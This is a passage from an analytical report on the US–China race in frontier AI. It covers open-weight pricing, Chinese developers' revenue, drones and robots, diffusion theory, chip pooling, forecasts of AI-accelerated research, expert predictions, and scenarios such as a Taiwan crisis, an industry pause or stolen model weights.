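Subsidies that raised sales also lowered later costs, because battery makers improve by making batteries. Copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, but the developer doesn't learn anything from making more copies.

Volume still helps spread the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train. If customers use it for one quadrillion tokens, the developer has to recover $0.30 per million tokens. At ten quadrillion, that falls to $0.03.

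But open weights weaken this benefit, because other companies can run the same model and keep the revenue. On OpenRouter, several providers often compete to serve one model. If they handled nine of the ten quadrillion tokens and paid the developer nothing, the developer would again need to recover $0.30 on each million tokens it served itself. BYD, by contrast, earns revenue on every car it exports.

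Paid use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the price fell by 84%, but a learning curve can explain at most part of that fall. According to 凤凰网, OpenRouter attributes 33% of it to reusing stored input, 28% to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, and 16% to a higher share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Companies may have got better at storing input through practice, but the other two causes have nothing to do with learning. OpenAI likewise credited its September price cuts to better methods for running models and storing input.

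Users can also show a developer where its model fails. In Fortune (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Chinese users as "real-time testers at scale". The developer learns most when people use its own app, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately sends it no data.

### Customers who pay little

Low revenue at home is a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for carmakers, who charged for every car. AI coding tools in China cost around 20 yuan ($3) a month, according to IDC's *Asia Pacific FutureScape 2026 China AI Excerpt* (2025).

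*Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (The Star, 2025) reports that only four of the 100 private developers with the highest-earning AI apps in August 2025 were Chinese. These four earned $447 million a year, or 1.23% of the list's $36.4 billion total. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $24 billion of that total, and without them the Chinese share would be 3.6%. The list excludes publicly traded companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

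China's share has probably grown since then. In the mid-2026 revenue figures, which include some listed companies, seven Chinese developers account for about 9% of the combined revenue of those seven plus OpenAI and Anthropic.

As with cars, weak profits at home push Chinese AI companies abroad. Of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps, 19 make most of their money overseas. Some American start-ups have switched to Chinese models to save money (Ruwitch, 2026, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*).

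But customers have to trust an AI provider with their data, which makes selling abroad harder. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan soon banned it from government devices. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models altogether. Companies can avoid sharing their data by running an open-weight model on their own servers, but then the Chinese developer may earn nothing.

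The Chinese state can make up for some of the missing demand through procurement and state-owned companies. Boullenois and colleagues describe a "step change" in the state's willingness to pay for bringing new technologies to market.

This spreads AI, but it may pull start-ups away from the frontier. Rui Ma, founder of Tech Buzz China, says Chinese start-ups have favoured public-sector projects because they bring in money quickly, while winning customers worldwide takes much more capital. A city office that wants help processing forms doesn't need the world's best model and won't pay for one.

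### Cars, drones and robots

The EV method fits AI best when the product is a machine. In Arab News' *Overcapacity is China’s biggest AI advantage*, Angela Zhang argues that surplus production, usually a weakness of China's economy, helps here:

1. Overcapacity makes electric cars cheap, so more people buy them.
2. More than 60% of the electric cars sold in China have driver assistance, often at no extra charge.
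3. These cars collect data on what their sensors detect and how drivers react.
4. Companies use the data to improve the software and send updates to the cars.

This is close to learning by doing, and Chinese companies have begun to export the results. WeRide has robotaxi permits in eight countries and runs more than 100 robotaxis in the Middle East.

Drones are following a similar course. At least 45 local governments have announced drone industrial parks. DJI, which has 70% to 80% of the world market for civilian drones, recently cut its prices in China by more than 20%. It says its farm drones spray about a third of the country's farmland.

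Humanoid robots are at an earlier and more speculative stage. More than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years of the industry ministry naming the robots a priority in November 2023. Chinese start-ups in robotics and other physical AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. Unitree, the best-known humanoid maker, was fairly obscure before the ministry's announcement and has since sought a stock market valuation of 42 billion yuan. Many of the new companies will probably fail, as most electric car start-ups did.

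China's large lead in factory robots is still growing. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, compared with 34,000 in American factories, and Froman notes that Chinese companies now make most of the robots installed there. Many industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement, so a better sign of AI use is that nearly half of the manufacturing equipment sold in China in the year before Froman wrote had machine vision, predictive maintenance or autonomous control.

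None of this gives China a better general-purpose model. Data from millions of cars is valuable for driving, but it won't do much to help a model prove theorems or find software flaws. Zhang accepts that China still trails in frontier models, but she thinks the US focuses too much on them and not enough on the machines.

### Could leading in use matter more?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it most widely, even if it didn't invent it. These technologies take decades to raise productivity because thousands of companies have to change how they work. Ding rejects the common idea that a country rises by dominating an important new industry and collecting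 the profits before others catch up.

Ding compares three industrial revolutions. Britain's advantage in the first came largely from its many skilled mechanics, who spread machinery through the economy. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and standardised production across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, yet the US benefited more from computers because it trained far more software engineers.

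The theory doesn't necessarily favour China. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was better at producing new technology than at getting it widely used. The AI+ Initiative and cheap open-weight models may have reduced this deficit, but surveys of AI use in the two countries are too inconsistent to show whether they have.

Froman asks what the first country to reach AGI could do to put itself in a completely different position if the other gets there within six months.

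The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help to improve itself, so an early lead may compound. Even if China stayed exactly six months behind, accelerating progress would widen the gap in capability. At some point, the US could find and exploit weaknesses that China can't yet detect.

AI may also spread too quickly for Ding's history to be a good guide. Factories had to replace their machinery to use electric motors, while a company can switch to a better AI model in an afternoon. But reorganising the company around the model takes much longer, and Ding's theory emphasises that reorganisation.

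OpenRouter's data offer some support to both sides. In early 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents. Once open-weight models became good enough, their share of tokens more than doubled within the year, so wide use clearly required capability. But the developers who had capable agents first lost most of the usage to Chinese developers. The early developers' lead still brought them most of the revenue, which they can spend on the next model.

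Ding's argument is more convincing if the US stays only a few months ahead and the benefits of AI come mainly from ordinary businesses using it, and much weaker if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months matters as much as a lead of years used to. In either case, wide use of AI would help China overtake the US in capability only if it also brought in the money, chips or research that China's frontier developers lack.

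## What would an all-out attempt look like, and who expects it to succeed?

In an all-out attempt, Beijing would concentrate China's scarce chips and best researchers in one or two frontier projects, which it hasn't started to do. Few people who have made public forecasts expect China to take the lead soon, though they don't all define a lead the same way.

### Pool the chips, build the machines or share the clusters

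The EV method spreads support across many companies and lets competition decide which survive. AI companies all need the same scarce chips, so each additional company Beijing supports leaves fewer chips for the strongest.

China could instead pool its chips. In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, the Chinese government nationalises AI research in mid-2026. It merges the leading companies' work under one developer, DeepCent, which gets about half of the country's AI compute and most of its new chips.

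China had not started a national AI project by mid-2026, but estimates suggest how much compute one could have had. At the start of the year, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about 1.8 million outside rented foreign data centres. Half of that 1.8 million would have given a single project about 900,000, roughly half of what OpenAI was using.

But China can pool its existing chips only once. After that, the project's compute would grow with the country's total supply, which rose about 2.5-fold over the past year, while OpenAI's compute quadrupled. If both rates continued, the project's compute would fall from half of OpenAI's to a third within a year.

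Pooling would also take chips away from serving paying customers, which would cut the revenue that developers need. The chips come from different makers and sit in many places, so engineers would struggle to combine them in one training run. Officials would have to pick the right team to back.

Fear of American models could change Beijing's mind. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile forces could use AI to find and "weaponize" software flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). His warning was about security and did not call for a national project.

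Beijing has already begun a crash programme for chipmaking machines. If it works, every Chinese developer will benefit for years. But chips made with Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive in volume before 2030, so Beijing is betting that the US won't have an unassailable lead by then. Meanwhile, its protection of Chinese chipmakers deprives Chinese labs of some Nvidia chips they could use now.

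Beijing could also let developers keep competing but have them share computing infrastructure. This option is the closest to its current policy, preserves many different research efforts and is fairly cheap. Using 50% of a data centre's capacity instead of 25% doubles its output without any new chips. But shared clusters help at the frontier only if one developer can use a whole cluster for weeks. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, so the state could in principle lend it to seven developers a year.

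Of the three approaches, pooling would give a frontier developer the largest boost within a year. Its appeal therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders think the next year or two will decide the race.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Some American forecasters think the next year or two could be decisive, because AI has begun to do a large share of the work of improving AI. OpenAI published some of the most detailed evidence in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The table shows how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

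| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models and serve them to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase since March doesn't measure capability alone.

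If most of the increase is real, it gives an idea of how much less capable a lagging lab's agents would be. In October, a lab seven months behind OpenAI would have had agents about as good as OpenAI's were in March. OpenAI's March agents completed half as many of the shorter tasks as its October agents did, and little more than a third as many of the longer ones.

Agents are also expensive to run. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, at least three times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but Chinese labs would still need a lot of chips to use agents this heavily.

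#### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much closer in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

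Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' August model put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.7 are both uncertain. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would have sped up progress by only 8%. If AI explains less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli thinks, the 1.7 would fall below 1.45.

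Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
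| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods start from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group has also changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They want the industry to pause frontier development, so early dates help their case. Still, if these dates are even roughly right, China's new chip machines will come too late to affect this stage of the race.

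#### A shorter lag and a wider gap

Because Anthropic's models are improving faster, the gap in capability could widen even if China's lag in months shrinks. On the index that METR used, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. A follower eight months behind was 10 points below the leader at the old pace, but a follower only six months behind is 14.5 points below at the new pace. If that follower still improves at 15 points a year, it needs almost a year to reach the leader's present level.

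Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argued in December 2026 that if the strongest models help build their successors, a fairly stable lag could become a lasting difference in research speed. American companies are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models while using those models more and more in their own research, so less of their progress reaches China and more of it goes into the next American model. Qi accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence that such a difference has formed. He is more hopeful about video generation and robotics, where Chinese companies have their own large sources of data.

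*RSI技术版图更新* (2026), a long technical review by Wang Lingyi 王零壹 in November, was more cautious. It found no complete loop in which AI improves itself without people. The strongest results came from agents that rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and memory. One such system raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60% to 85.6% with no change to the model itself. Systems that change a model's parameters had worked only in small experiments. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code changes went through with very little human involvement.

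Some of this evidence is encouraging for China. A lab can improve the software around an open-weight model without training a new model, and other labs can copy the idea. Chinese developers can also use their own agents for research. If they had the same compute and staff as American labs, they could follow the same path a few months later, and the lag in months would stay constant however fast the leader accelerated.

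Chinese labs have less compute than American ones, though. Automated researchers still have to run experiments, and Wang cites work in which checking whether a change had helped took up 75% to 94% of the cost. The chip shortage limits American labs too, so it could slow the acceleration for everyone, but Chinese labs would still run fewer experiments.

### Who expects China to take the lead?

On 10 January 2026, a moderator at a summit in Beijing asked leading Chinese researchers how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Only Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a number. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports his answer as 20%, which he called optimistic. CNN's John Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying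 "Below 20 percent". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates another remark from the discussion as "The probability isn't very large, but it is real."

Lin's main reason was compute. He said the US had 10 to 100 times as much as China and put a large share of it into the next generation of models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs just to meet current demand. Alibaba would benefit from better access to chips, so he had some reason to stress the shortage. But such a low forecast didn't help his company's image, which makes it more believable.

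Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who drew his comparison with electric cars at this summit, thought China was highly likely to take the lead if it solved its problems with chips and lithography. He said it also needed customers willing to pay and more researchers willing to explore unproven ideas. Those are large conditions, and Yao works for a company that was investing heavily in catching up. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap might not have narrowed at all, even though his company had just listed in Hong Kong and its new shareholders would have preferred to hear that it had.

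Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC the same month that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese developers hadn't yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. He competes with those developers, but his view on this point is close to Yao's.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the most quoted prediction when he told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He blamed new state regulations in the US and praised Beijing's energy subsidies. Later that day he said China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. In December he praised the growth in China's energy capacity but called Nvidia "generations ahead" in chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and Huang was arguing against regulation, so his remarks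 are weak evidence about who will have the best models.

Outside experts are divided, partly because they are answering different questions. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point to China's shortage of compute, weak consumer demand and party control of the economy. They put the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, a five-to-one ratio that is well below Lin's range. They also claim, more broadly, that industrial revolutions begin only in advanced democratic capitalist countries. This claim rests on very few cases and is more about transforming an economy than building the best model.

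Opinions also shifted with the latest releases. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks after releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, which owns his newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told him, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on." In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", though Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already fallen from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking. The Chinese commentator Huang Ping 黄平 had argued in July that the gap was still widening, and his argument looks stronger in December than it did then.

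State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* says China could, but "lead" here means first place on a major public leaderboard, which a Chinese developer could reach with one well-timed release.

Older forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2023 article, Domino Theory collected three of them:

- Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, expected China's data and fierce competition to outweigh America's better engineers once AI moved from discovery to implementation. Chinese models have spread widely, but they haven't passed the best American ones.
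- Ian Hogarth, the author of the State of AI report, thought export controls made it unlikely that China would race ahead of OpenAI or DeepMind. He has been right so far.
- The technology analyst Dan Wang expected the controls to speed up China's chip industry in the long run by forcing companies to buy Chinese chips. They have done so, but Chinese chips remain far behind.

### Events that could change the order

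#### A crisis over Taiwan

A war or blockade would hurt American chip supplies more than Chinese ones, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan while SMIC makes most of Huawei's in China. But American companies would keep the chips they already had. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 26 years to produce as much computing power as Nvidia will this year. The US advantage would shrink faster than this because chips wear out and become outdated, but probably not within a year or two. China would also risk losing its remaining access to foreign chips, memory and machine parts.

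The influence could also run the other way. According to the introduction to Huang Ping's article, competition in AI directly affects China's room for manoeuvre on its most important sovereignty question, presumably Taiwan.

#### An American slowdown or slump

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. If American labs stopped improving their models for six months, Chinese labs would probably get much closer but not ahead. As of July, they looked likely to match Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its release. A pause of a year or more might let them catch up. If American labs delayed releases but continued their research, Chinese labs would gain nothing and would have fewer new models to learn from.

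Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If China joined and complied, the US could pause without losing its lead.

A fall in investment would have a slower effect, since developers would still have their existing data centres. Chinese companies could help cause such a fall. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) warns that cheap Chinese models increase the risk of an American AI bubble. Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, used the Chinese model Kimi K2 for much of his company's work because he found it better and far cheaper than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If many customers did the same, American developers would struggle to earn the revenue their investors expect. But even a large slump would probably leave American spending well above China's.

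#### A new technical approach

A new method of building AI could make American experience and computing power less valuable, much as batteries made experience with petrol engines less valuable. Tang Jie thinks returns from brute-force scaling are falling, and wants researchers to measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of resources. He hopes Zhipu will lead the next change of approach.

Even optimists doubt that China will be the first to develop a new AI paradigm. When the moderator asked who was most likely to lead one by 2027, Yao chose OpenAI. He said Chinese labs prefer proven methods and invest much less in uncertain ones, such as models that keep learning after training. Lin pointed out that American labs have enough chips to risk wasting some on exploration. If a Chinese lab made the breakthrough and published it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot usually do, American labs could try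 it at a larger scale within months. The Chinese lab would probably have a lasting lead only if it kept the discovery secret or if extra compute hardly improved it.

#### Stolen models

Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive, since its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model called Agent-2, which intensifies the rivalry.

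If China stole the weights of an American model, it would immediately have an equally good one. But the American developer would keep improving its own, and China would have fewer chips to run copies. On Guo and Xu's figures, it could run about a fifth as many AI researchers as the US. Stealing the training recipe might help China more in the long run, because its developers could use it to train new models and would learn which methods work. Even then, China would pull ahead only if it improved on what it had stolen faster than the Americans improved their own models, or if the Americans had stopped.
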